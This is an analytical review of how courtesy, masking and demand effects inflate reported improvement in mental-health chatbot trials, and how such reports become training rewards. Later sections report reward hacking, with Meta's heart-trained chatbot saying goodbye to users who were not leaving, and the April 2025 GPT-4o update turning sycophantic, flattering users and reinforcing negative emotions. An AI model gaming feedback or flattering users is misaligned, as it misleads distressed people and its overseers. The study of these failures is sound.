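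This kind of masking is hard to measure because it looks like improvement. Suppose that 100 users mention suicidal thoughts, all of them see a helpline message, and 60 don't mention the thoughts again. Some of the 60 may have called the helpline and felt better. Others may have dropped the subject to avoid seeing the message again, or simply closed the app. The company's records look the same in each case. Similarly, if mentions of suicide fell in the month after a company introduced a new crisis response, it could wrongly conclude that its users were in less danger.

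A strong reply is that crisis responses can save lives, which matters more than accurate data. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* cites meta-analyses which found that crisis helplines reduce emotional distress and the risk of suicide. Those findings are about people who reached a helpline, so a message referring users to one helps in this way only if they act on it. Without a crisis response, though, users are left with the chatbot's own reply, which may do harm. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which a small share of companion users disclosed a mental health crisis, and the chatbots' replies were often inadequate or even potentially harmful.

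In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 users with suicidal thoughts would mention them to a chatbot that offered only sympathy, and 320 would mention them to one that also pointed to a helpline. Adding the helpline means that 80 users keep quiet and lose any benefit of telling the chatbot, while 320 gain a route to human help. If even a few of the 320 survive because they use it, the helpline is worth the loss of candour. The tradeoff is harder to judge if the 80 are the users in most danger, or if keeping quiet with the chatbot makes them less likely to tell a person later.

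So the reply is a good argument for responding to signs of risk, but some responses are still better than others. Many of the therapy clients who hid suicidal thoughts feared being hospitalised even for mild ones. By analogy, users might hold back less if a chatbot explained early on what it does and doesn't pass on, and if it answered a passing dark thought differently from a plan. It would still have to respond firmly to a plan, even if some users then said less.

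## How much measured improvement may be expectation

A user may also report feeling better because she can tell that improvement is expected. She may be masking, rating her distress lower than it is. Or the expectation may really make her feel better, in which case her report is accurate even if the chatbot's advice did nothing. In a trial that measures distress before and after some weeks of chatbot use, both appear as improvement, as do several changes unrelated to expectation.

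### Participants who want the experiment to work

Orne became interested in demand characteristics because the people in his experiments were so obliging. When he asked acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups, they asked why, while people who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment asked where to do them. In pilot studies, his team gave people 2,000 sheets of random digits, each of which required 224 additions. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participant did. People went on for hours even when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. When asked about it later, they said they had taken it for a test of endurance or something similar.

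These groups had only three or four people each, so the stories illustrate compliance but don't measure it. Orne concluded that participants feel they have a stake in the research and want to be useful, so they tend to behave in ways that confirm the hypothesis, largely without realising it.

Participants who want to confirm a study's hypothesis have to work out what it is. Orne pointed out that this is easy when they take the same test before and after a treatment, since anyone can see that the researcher expects a change. Most trials of support chatbots have this design.

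Orne also suspected that a cue can be too obvious. Participants who are fully aware of what the researcher hopes for may try so hard to be honest that they bias their answers in the opposite direction. If he was right, a chatbot that keeps asking whether the user feels better could get lower ratings than one that asks once.

### How large the effect is

Researchers usually measure demand effects by telling some participants the hypothesis, telling others nothing or the opposite, and comparing their answers. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, by Coles and colleagues, combined 252 results from 52 such studies. On average, participants' answers shifted 0.21 standard deviations toward the stated hypothesis.

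The effect varies widely around that average. Coles and colleagues estimate that in a new study it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 standard deviations toward the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them run against the hypothesis, which fits Orne's suspicion about obvious cues. With this much variation, an analyst can't correct a trial by subtracting 0.21 from its result.

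Large online experiments have found even less. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news stories from different outlets, and some read beforehand that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. Knowing the hypothesis did not make people more likely to confirm it in any of the experiments.

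Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the bonus raised the measured effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about war with democracies and by about 5 in one about welfare. It had no detectable effect in samples from another survey company, whose participants paid less attention. Many participants couldn't identify the hypothesis even after reading it.

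This inattention is a reason to be careful about applying the result to mood ratings. Each participant in a survey experiment sees only one version of the materials, so to help the researchers she has to work out what the other versions say and which answer would produce the difference they want. Mummolo and Peterson's participants may have been unable to do this. A user who rates her distress before and after a conversation can easily see that a lower second number is the desired answer, so she only has to be willing to give it.

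Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, tested something closer to a mood check-in. In one of their three experiments, 749 people rated their warmth toward their own political side on a 100-point scale, saw an image not expected to have any effect, and rated their warmth again. The team told one group that it expected warmth to rise, and 60% of that group later named this as the hypothesis, compared with 31% of the group told nothing. Although most of the first group knew what the researchers expected and could have given higher ratings to match, their ratings rose by 0.04 points, compared with 0.14 in the second group.

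The other two experiments involved a moral dilemma and sharing a dollar with a stranger. Given the data from all three, a demand effect above 0.2 standard deviations is unlikely. But most people have settled feelings about their political side, so they may be harder to sway than someone deciding whether her anxiety is a 5 or a 6.

Asking people directly for help changes their answers more than telling them the hypothesis does. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, pushed people in opposite directions in eleven economic games to find the range in which unbiased answers probably lie. According to Woodley and colleagues' summary, stating what the researchers expected made no significant difference in nine of the eleven. Telling people they would be doing the researchers a favour moved their choices by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations. When another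 team used the same appeal in four other tasks, the effects were small and inconsistent. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the recent evidence and conclude that these effects probably have limited impact.

Coles and colleagues found larger demand effects in person than online. Woodley and colleagues think demand may also matter more when the cues are subtle, the task is ambiguous or the participants are new to research. Several of these conditions apply to someone using a support chatbot. Feelings are hard to rate, and a user may never have taken part in a study. Unlike the players in the economic games, she loses no money by giving the answer that others want. She may also feel some rapport with the chatbot, which anonymous survey-takers don't feel with a researcher. But a user outside a trial has no experiment to help succeed,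 and she has a practical reason to be accurate if the app uses her answers to decide what to offer her next.

An effect of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 0.4 points on a 0-to-10 distress scale with a standard deviation of 2. On the PHQ-9, which had a standard deviation of about 5.7 in one of the trials below, it would be about 1.2 points out of 27. An error of that size hardly matters when a clinician assesses a single patient, but it is a substantial part of the improvement that chatbot trials typically report.

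### The same chatbot with a different introduction

Expectations can change how people see the helper as well as how they rate themselves. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness, empathy and effectiveness*. Before people talked to a mental health chatbot, the team told each person that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. The chatbot was otherwise the same. People who believed it was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The description had a larger effect with a chatbot based on a language model than with a simple scripted one.

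The experiment used a model that is now several generations old and measured opinions of the chatbot rather than changes in depression. So it shows that an introduction can change the answer to "was it helpful?", but not that one can change a PHQ-9 score.

People who expected a caring chatbot also tended to write to it more warmly, and the language model replied in kind, which seemed to confirm what they had been told. Such a user could have a better conversation and feel better because of it. Her high rating would then be accurate, even though it depended on how the chatbot was introduced to her. *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* argues that generative AI could strengthen placebo effects in this way, and also nocebo effects, where people do worse because they expect to.

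### A trial with a waiting list

The best-known trial of a support chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built and trained on therapist-patient dialogues written by experts. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports that the team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team gave 106 of them Therabot at once and put the others on a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted users every day to talk to it. They could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts.

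Participants in the Therabot trial reported their own symptoms. Among those with depression, scores fell by 6.1 points in four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list, according to the trial's report in *NEJM AI*. In the same report, Therabot's advantage was 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorders, depending on when the team measured it.

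These are large effects. Judging by the waiting-list group, more than 40% of the fall in depression would probably have happened without Therabot, which leaves 3.5 points to explain. A demand effect of average size would account for roughly a third of that, so demand alone is unlikely to explain all of it. But the groups differed in much more than the quality of Therabot's advice. The Therabot group had the treatment it had signed up for and a daily reminder to use it, while the other group was still waiting. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot's inappropriate replies 13 times.

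The users also had more reason to answer kindly. They spent about six hours with Therabot on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) presents this bond as a sign of success, which it may well be, but it also gave some participants a reason to report improvement out of loyalty in the final questionnaire. In their summary, Heinz and colleagues call for future trials with an active control, meaning a comparison group that also does something that could plausibly help.

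### Trials with another chatbot or a sham

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to one of three groups for three weeks. They asked one group to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, a chatbot built for solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps toward a goal. They asked another to have nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapist. The third group only filled in the questionnaires.

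Compared with the third group, PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. The difference between the two chatbots was 0.2 points.

| Comparison | Advantage in depression scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Therabot against a waiting list | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| ChatMind against questionnaires only (Kuta and colleagues) | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT against questionnaires only (Kuta and colleagues) | 0.44 |
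| ChatMind against ChatGPT (Kuta and colleagues) | 0.03 |

The table does not show that almost all of Therabot's benefit was expectation. Therabot's users had diagnosed conditions and more room to improve, and ChatGPT is not a sham treatment. If talking through a problem with any capable chatbot helps, the difference between two capable chatbots will be close to zero. The difference would also be close to zero if neither chatbot helped and both groups' scores improved because they expected to get better.

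The trial was also too small to show whether the chatbots were equally good. The plausible range for the difference between them was from 0.46 standard deviations in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. Only 92 people completed the final survey, and people who were keener on AI at the start were more likely to complete it. This can raise the average result even if nobody hides how they feel, because people who were disappointed have dropped out.

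Kuta and colleagues also measured depression on a second scale, where the advantages over the questionnaire group were only 0.25 and 0.12 standard deviations, and neither was significant. Well-being hardly changed. Someone who wanted to please the researchers would presumably have reported improvement on every form, so this counts somewhat against general politeness as the explanation.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* shows a similar pattern in a larger body of evidence, combining trials of chatbots that deliver a common form of talking therapy. Depression improved by 0.40 standard deviations more than in the control groups across ten studies, but anxiety improved by only 0.03 more across eight. If courtesy or demand produced most of the benefit, it is hard to see why it would affect depression and not anxiety. One possible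 explanation is that participants in a trial advertised as being about depression know which scores they are supposed to improve.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of trials with adolescents and young adults, reports a similar advantage for depression of 0.43 standard deviations over various control groups. Chatbots that choose from prepared replies had the most reliable effects, while the estimate for generative chatbots was too imprecise to be statistically significant. If users gave more favorable reports to chatbots that seem more like people, one might expect the generative ones to have the clearest advantage. They did not, but there were too few trials of them to put much weight on this.

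A sham app looks like a treatment but leaves out the part that is supposed to work. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* combined trial results from people who used such apps. Their depression scores improved by a small to moderate amount, and those who started with high PHQ-9 scores improved more. A new app would have to beat this improvement, although it includes ordinary recovery as well as expectation.

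Believing in a treatment doesn't always lead people to report improvement. In *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, all but one of the participants thought the sham app was a real intervention, yet their self-reported depression did not change significantly. They had joined because of opioid use, so they may have been less depressed to begin with and had less reason to think the study was testing their mood.

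A sham chatbot is harder to make than a sham app. Sensible replies to someone in distress may really help, so subtracting the sham's results would remove part of the benefit the trial is looking for, while bad replies would show users which group they are in. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial that avoided this problem by asking a narrower question. For two weeks, 160 people used the self-help chatbot Woebot with either generative AI or scripted rules only, and neither they nor the researchers were supposed to know which. Both groups had the same friendly character to please, so any difference would be easier to attribute to the generative AI. But the design can't show whether Woebot is better than nothing. Because choosing a control is difficult, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) have set out a plan to review the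 controls used in such trials, in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*.

In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people's reported loneliness fell more after talking to an AI companion than after watching YouTube videos, and about as much as after talking to another person. Participants had underestimated how much the companion would help, which is evidence that they weren't just reporting the improvement they expected. This doesn't rule out demand effects, because someone who expects little from a chatbot can still guess what the researchers hope to hear.

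### Other reasons why scores fall

Distress scores often fall for reasons that involve neither the chatbot nor any wish to please.

Some measured improvement may be regression to the mean. Trials usually admit people because their symptom scores are high. Some of them are having an unusually bad fortnight, or ticked a higher box than they normally would, so their next score will probably be closer to their average.

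**Natural recovery.** Many episodes of distress pass on their own, as when an exam is over or a person finds a new job.

People tend to report more symptoms the first time they fill in a questionnaire than they do later, even if nothing has changed. This resembles the hello-goodbye effect in therapy, but it can happen without a helper whom the person wants to impress or thank.

A user's answers can change because her standard for what counts as a symptom has changed. After weeks of reading about depression, she may count only the days when she couldn't get out of bed as days of feeling down. Her answer can then drop from "nearly every day" to "several days" although her mood is the same. She may also report more symptoms if she learns to notice ones she used to ignore.

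A hypothetical trial shows which of these causes a control group removes. Three hundred people with high PHQ-9 scores are randomly assigned to a waiting list, a sham chatbot that makes pleasant conversation, or a chatbot that offers real support. Everyone fills in the same form at the start and again after four weeks. The table shows how many points each cause takes off the average score. The figure for masking is the amount it increased between the two forms.

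| Cause of the fall | Waiting list | Sham chatbot | Support chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Natural recovery | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Higher first answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Real relief from expecting help | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Changed inner standard | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Real benefit of the support | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Total fall** | **3.0** | **4.5** | **7.0** |

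Without a control group, the researchers would credit the support chatbot with all 7 points. Comparing its users with the waiting list removes the 3 points due to regression, recovery and higher first answers, which affect both groups equally. Of the remaining 4 points, 2.5 are real relief, 1 is masking and 0.5 comes from the changed standard.

Comparing the real chatbot with the sham one leaves 2.5 points of measured improvement. This comparison removes the relief that comes from expecting help, which is appropriate for testing whether the support itself works, but not for testing whether people are better off with the chatbot than without it. It removes only half of the masking, because in this example users mask more for the chatbot that gave them real support. The remaining half is differential masking. A sham control removes all the masking only if people mask equally in both groups.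 Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because masking develops after assignment, in response to the chatbot people get.

A waiting list can make the bias worse. People who signed up for a chatbot and were told to wait may be disappointed, or may think they have to stay unwell to keep their place. If they overstated their final distress by half a point, their scores would fall by only 2.5 points and the chatbot's apparent advantage would grow to 4.5.

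The real trials differ in how much their untreated groups improved. People on Therabot's waiting list improved by 2.6 points, as one would expect of people chosen because they were unwell. Kuta and colleagues accepted volunteers regardless of their scores, and their questionnaire group got worse by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. That group was asked not to use any chatbot for psychological help during the study, and their only reward was access to ChatMind afterwards. Some of ChatMind's advantage could therefore come from that group's disappointment.

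### Moods judged from the wording of chats

Companies with millions of users can look for improvement without running a trial. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that users' wording grew more positive during conversations. The study started with about 4.5 million conversations from 13 days in April 2025 and identified 131,484 of them as affective, meaning that people were looking for things such as advice, counselling or company.

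The sentiment analysis covered fewer conversations because it excluded roleplay and any chat with fewer than six messages from the user. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) explains that a small version of Claude rated users' words as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. The team converted these ratings to a scale from −1 to +1, then compared each user's first three messages with their last three.

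The rise was slight. Anthropic shows the average in a chart but gives no figure for it in the text. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were uncommon.

A rise this small could come entirely from users' closing thanks. One step on the scale is 0.5, so if a closing "thanks, that helps" raised the score of one conversation in ten by one step, the average would rise by 0.05 without anyone feeling better. Anthropic notes that people may describe their problems in their first messages and then discuss them in more neutral language. The analysis had no control group, so it can't separate either pattern from relief.

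The scoring instructions make the measure especially easy to distort. The model had instructions to ignore the subject of a message and rate only the emotion it expressed, with relief listed among the positive signs. The example given of a positive message was "I feel such peace thinking about death". This measures tone consistently, but a user who hides her despair behind calm words would count as doing well, and so would one who had become calm because she had decided to die.

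In tests, the model correctly told positive film reviews from negative ones 92% of the time. It was right 68% of the time on tweets, which could also be neutral. Random errors of this kind largely cancel over many thousands of conversations, but the effect of polite endings doesn't, and a more accurate model would still rate them as positive.

Anthropic says it can't draw causal conclusions about users' emotional lives outside the chat. The data are more useful for its main concern, which was whether conversations spiral downward. If many users had become much more distressed while talking to Claude, some would probably have shown it in their wording, but sharp declines were rare. This is fair evidence against frequent, dramatic harm within a single conversation, but much weaker evidence that people left feeling better.

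## How users' reports become training signals

Developers can use reports of improvement to train a chatbot as well as to evaluate it. Errors in the reports then affect what the chatbot writes to every user.

### From a remark to the model's weights

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine which words are likely, and training adjusts them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and tune it on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, software scores them, and the weights shift to make high-scoring responses more likely. Users' reports can help determine those scores.

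Suppose the woman who can't sleep before her hospital appointment types "thanks, I feel better now". The company collects the conversation, and its software might label the chatbot's last reply 1 because she thanked it, and label replies that got no thanks 0. The label doesn't record why she thanked it, so the reply gets the same 1 whether it calmed her or she only wanted to go to bed.

One label is of little use, because the chatbot will never have exactly this conversation again. The company therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, on a large number of labelled replies, so that it can predict how likely any new reply is to earn a 1. The chatbot then writes several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and training moves the chatbot toward the best one. With more replies to choose from, selection pushes the chatbot further toward whatever the reward model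 scores highest, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Before a release, the company usually runs an A/B test, in which it tries the new version on a small share of users and compares their feedback with that of people using the old one.

Users' courtesy distorts this process mainly when it varies from reply to reply, as with differential masking between two versions of a chatbot. Suppose a warm reply and a plain one help equally, but 15% of unhelped users thank the chatbot for the warm one and only 5% for the plain one. The reward model will then score warm replies higher.

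### Hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Hearts were most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to close a conversation warmly.

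The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. If a new user's share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This suggests that hearts reflect satisfaction to some degree, but continued use is a poor measure of emotional support, since someone who has recovered may have no reason to come back.

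The team trained the reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. Each example contained a reply, the message it answered and up to ten earlier turns. Replies without a heart were labeled 0, so a reply that comforted someone who never uses reactions was treated as a failure. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. The model was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores.

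Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to the heart score. All three learned from reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting of the heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
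| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one, in live tests with at least a million prompts per version. Hearts are rare, so these increases amount to roughly 100 and 280 more per million messages. The smaller rise is much less certain than the larger one, with a plausible range from 0.7% to 18.7%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the team treated every prompt as independent although one user can give many hearts.

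The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the version that weighted hearts lightly and about 16% in the version that weighted them heavily. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from another reward model and its zero point is arbitrary, but the second drop is clearly larger. Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both versions.

In the chatbot's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The trained versions said "bye" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version kept saying goodbye to a user who typed gibberish. When a user greeted the moderate version partway through a conversation, it said how nice the chat had been and wished the user a wonderful day.

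Users had reacted to goodbye messages with hearts because they were leaving. The reward model associated hearts with goodbyes, so the trained model said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score by exploiting a surface feature without doing what the score was meant to measure.

The word "bye" can't explain much of the 28% rise, though. An extra 2% or so of replies contained it, and if each drew hearts at twice the usual rate, total hearts would rise by only about 2%. The rest presumably came from other changes, such as a more cheerful tone and other ways of ending the conversation. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People may be most courteous in these conversations, or they may benefit most from warmth there.

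One of the team's examples shows how this could matter in emotional support. A user said their day was going badly. Both the baseline and the moderate version offered sympathy and asked whether the user would like to talk about it. The baseline then asked what was on the user's mind, while the moderate version said tough times are temporary and listed resources. Han and colleagues think leaving out the follow-up question made a heart more likely. But a system that asks fewer questions has fewer chances to discover that someone is still distressed.

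The study is good evidence that a model can pick up a habit from training on users' courtesy. It provides very little evidence about masking, because nobody asked the users how they felt. A heart on a goodbye can be both polite and sincere if the user feels much better. The chatbot with more hearts might have left people with less, more, or the same amount of distress.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

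In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or more likely to give answers its user or rater would approve of rather than true or useful ones. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to the company, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

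OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Its early assessment was that this change, combined with others involving the model's memory of users and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a test with the thumbs data removed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem that data caused.

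OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In comments collected in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. But a company that ignored reactions would lose useful warnings, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, as OpenAI points out. This argument supports using thumbs-down data more strongly than using thumbs-up data, since people have little reason to give a thumbs-down out of politeness.

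OpenAI's pre-release A/B tests didn't catch the problem because they used reactions, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to produce. The few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Han and colleagues propose blocking any version that lowers the predicted number of hearts, but this check has the same weakness if the company has also trained on hearts. They recommend it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the heart score mainly captures a positive tone.

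After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, that hands-on testing would count for more, and that some updates would go to volunteers first. OpenAI had already promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine its training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy. Most of these changes affect how OpenAI decides whether to release a model, and none of them rules out using thumbs-up data as a reward.

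### Conversations selected by reported improvement

A heart or a thumbs-up is only loosely related to whether someone feels better. ESConv, a widely used collection of emotional-support conversations, includes a closer measure, because the people seeking help rated their distress before and after. For *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to talk in pairs, one as the help-seeker and the other as a trained supporter. The supporters were people, so the ratings are evidence about courtesy toward humans. The ratings matter here because developers use the conversations to train chatbots.

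Help-seekers' average distress rating fell from 4.04 out of 5 to 2.14, but they had plenty of cues about what the researchers hoped for. After every two new messages from the supporter, they answered the question "Do those messages help you feel better?" with one to five stars. About 80% of answers were four or five stars, and only 4% were one or two. In an example from the collection, a student whose school had closed ended by writing, "I feel better and will take some action this week," and her distress rating fell from 5 to 2. She may well have felt better, but she had been asked about it throughout the chat.

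About a quarter of the conversations were about past problems. People who had already got over a problem had to rate distress they were partly remembering, so it is harder to tell what a fall in their ratings means.

The researchers did use reported improvement as a filter, although not as an absolute one. Of 1,342 conversations that were finished and long enough, 1,053 passed an automatic check. The paper's appendix lists four criteria for the supporter and requires three of them:

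- The help-seeker's distress fell by at least one point.
- The help-seeker gave the supporter's empathy at least 3 out of 5.
- The help-seeker gave the relevance of the messages at least 4 out of 5.
- The supporter's messages averaged at least eight words.

If the help-seeker hadn't completed the final survey, the last two star ratings both had to be above four. A conversation could therefore pass without any reported improvement. But the first three criteria all depend on the help-seeker's ratings, and a polite help-seeker could raise all of those ratings.

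The team also rechecked 130 conversations that had passed although the help-seeker reported no improvement. It found that most of them had apparently read the distress scale backwards, and it revised the ratings in about 120 (92%) of the conversations. To decide, it looked at the stars given during the chat and written answers in the final survey. Someone who gave five stars throughout and then rated their distress as 5 may well have misread the scale, but may also have given the stars out of politeness and rated their distress honestly. Liu and colleagues describe no similar check on people who reported an improvement, some of whom could also have misread the scale.

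The simplest way to train a chatbot on ESConv teaches it to imitate the supporters in the selected conversations. Masking can therefore affect which supporters it imitates, but the distress ratings aren't used as a reward. The selected conversations seem to contain useful examples. In a comparison based on 100 conversations, people preferred a chatbot trained on them to the same chatbot without that training by 73 to 20. The team didn't train a model on the rejected conversations, so the comparison can't show whether the filter helped.

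Any flaw in the ESConv collection could affect many later studies. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) counted 330 citations of ESConv by June 2025, and researchers still use it as a standard for real human support. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the emotion in each help-seeker message. By these labels, 95.2% of ESConv conversations began negative and 67.3% ended positive.

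The labels classify gratitude, hope and serenity as signs of recovery. Gratitude was the most common label after neutral, at nearly 10% of help-seekers' messages. About half of the measured fall in distress came in the last fifth of the conversation, when people also say thank you. The other half came earlier, so closing courtesies can't explain the whole fall. Gong and colleagues suggest exploring emotion labels as rewards in future training. With these labels, training could reward a chatbot for a polite thank-you as if it were relief.

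### Rewards from simulated users

Real users are slow, expensive and sometimes vulnerable, so some researchers train support chatbots on simulated ones. The best example is RLVER, a method from the Chinese company Tencent. In Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, a language model plays a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, such as to be listened to or to get practical advice. After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator works through four steps:

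1. It considers whether the reply fits the user's personality and hidden wish.
2. It raises or lowers an emotion score, which can be anything from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points.
3. It writes the user's next message to suit the new score.
4. At the end of the conversation, the software divides the final score by 100 and uses the result as the chatbot's reward.

This order largely prevents masking from affecting the reward. A simulated user could write "thanks, I feel better" with a score of 30, and the chatbot would still get a reward of only 0.3. The software has a number for the simulated user's feeling and can ignore the words, whereas a company has to guess a real user's feeling from what they write.

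The simulator's instructions define emotion as a mixture of mood and participation, so the score reflects whether the character enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it, not whether their distress has eased. A person can enjoy talking to a chatbot and still be just as frightened afterward. Of the 500 training scenarios, 66 involve users who want the chatbot to agree that they are not at fault, and another 57 involve users who want praise for what they did. In those scenarios, the chatbot can raise the score by telling users what they want to hear.

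The instructions also allow simulated users to thank the chatbot and leave when the score reaches 100. When the score gets very low, they end the conversation without thanking it. A chatbot trained with these users will seldom encounter someone who thanks it just to get away, as real users sometimes do.

RLVER raised a small model's score on a test with similar simulated users from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the simulator's scores agree with a psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy. Neither the higher score nor this agreement shows that a real user's distress would fall.

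One of their experiments hints at how masking might affect training. They built a second set of simulated users who revealed less about their feelings and needs. Models trained with these users did worse, even on a test with the same kind of user. The better model scored 44.7 on that test after training with the reserved users and 59.6 after training with the more open ones. Reserved users may give a chatbot too little information to learn from. But they were also harder to please, accepting 33% of the chatbot's approaches instead of 52%, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

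Later methods have moved further from the user's report. In *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a judge model tracks how far a simulated user is from having their needs met. It uses three coordinates, for being understood, being comforted and being able to move forward, and zero on all three means that the user needs nothing more. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. If a reply moves the user from (3, 4, 0) to (0, 4, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 4 and the reply earns a reward of 1.

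The reward is the change after each reply, so a late reply gets no credit for earlier progress. A courteous message from the user changes the reward only if it leads the judge to overrate a reply. *Echo-N1* (2025) instead uses reward models that score how empathetic and how humanlike a reply is, so its chatbot can earn a high reward even if the user feels no better.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rewards of RLVER and MICA with a scoring guide that a model writes anew for each turn. The guide might emphasise comfort early in a conversation and practical help later. A separate language model scores the chatbot's reply against the guide. The team trained the model that writes the guides on examples from ESConv and another collection, and on 2,800 pairs of replies in which human raters had chosen the better one.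 Users' courtesy could affect this training through the conversations selected for ESConv. The raters had little reason to be polite, because they compared anonymous replies and had no relationship with the chatbot to protect.

But a judge model has its own biases. On one test, the best version of this method scored 83.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 38.4 with GPT-5.5. Both judges ranked it above the earlier methods, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gain.

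Researchers can design simulated users to mask their distress. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes simulated psychiatric patients who manage the impression they make, underreport risk or explain all their distress as stress and tiredness. In training, such a patient could tell the chatbot that everything is fine while the software kept a separate record of the patient's intended level of distress. If rewards were based on that record, the chatbot would earn nothing for drawing out a false reassurance and might learn to detect one.

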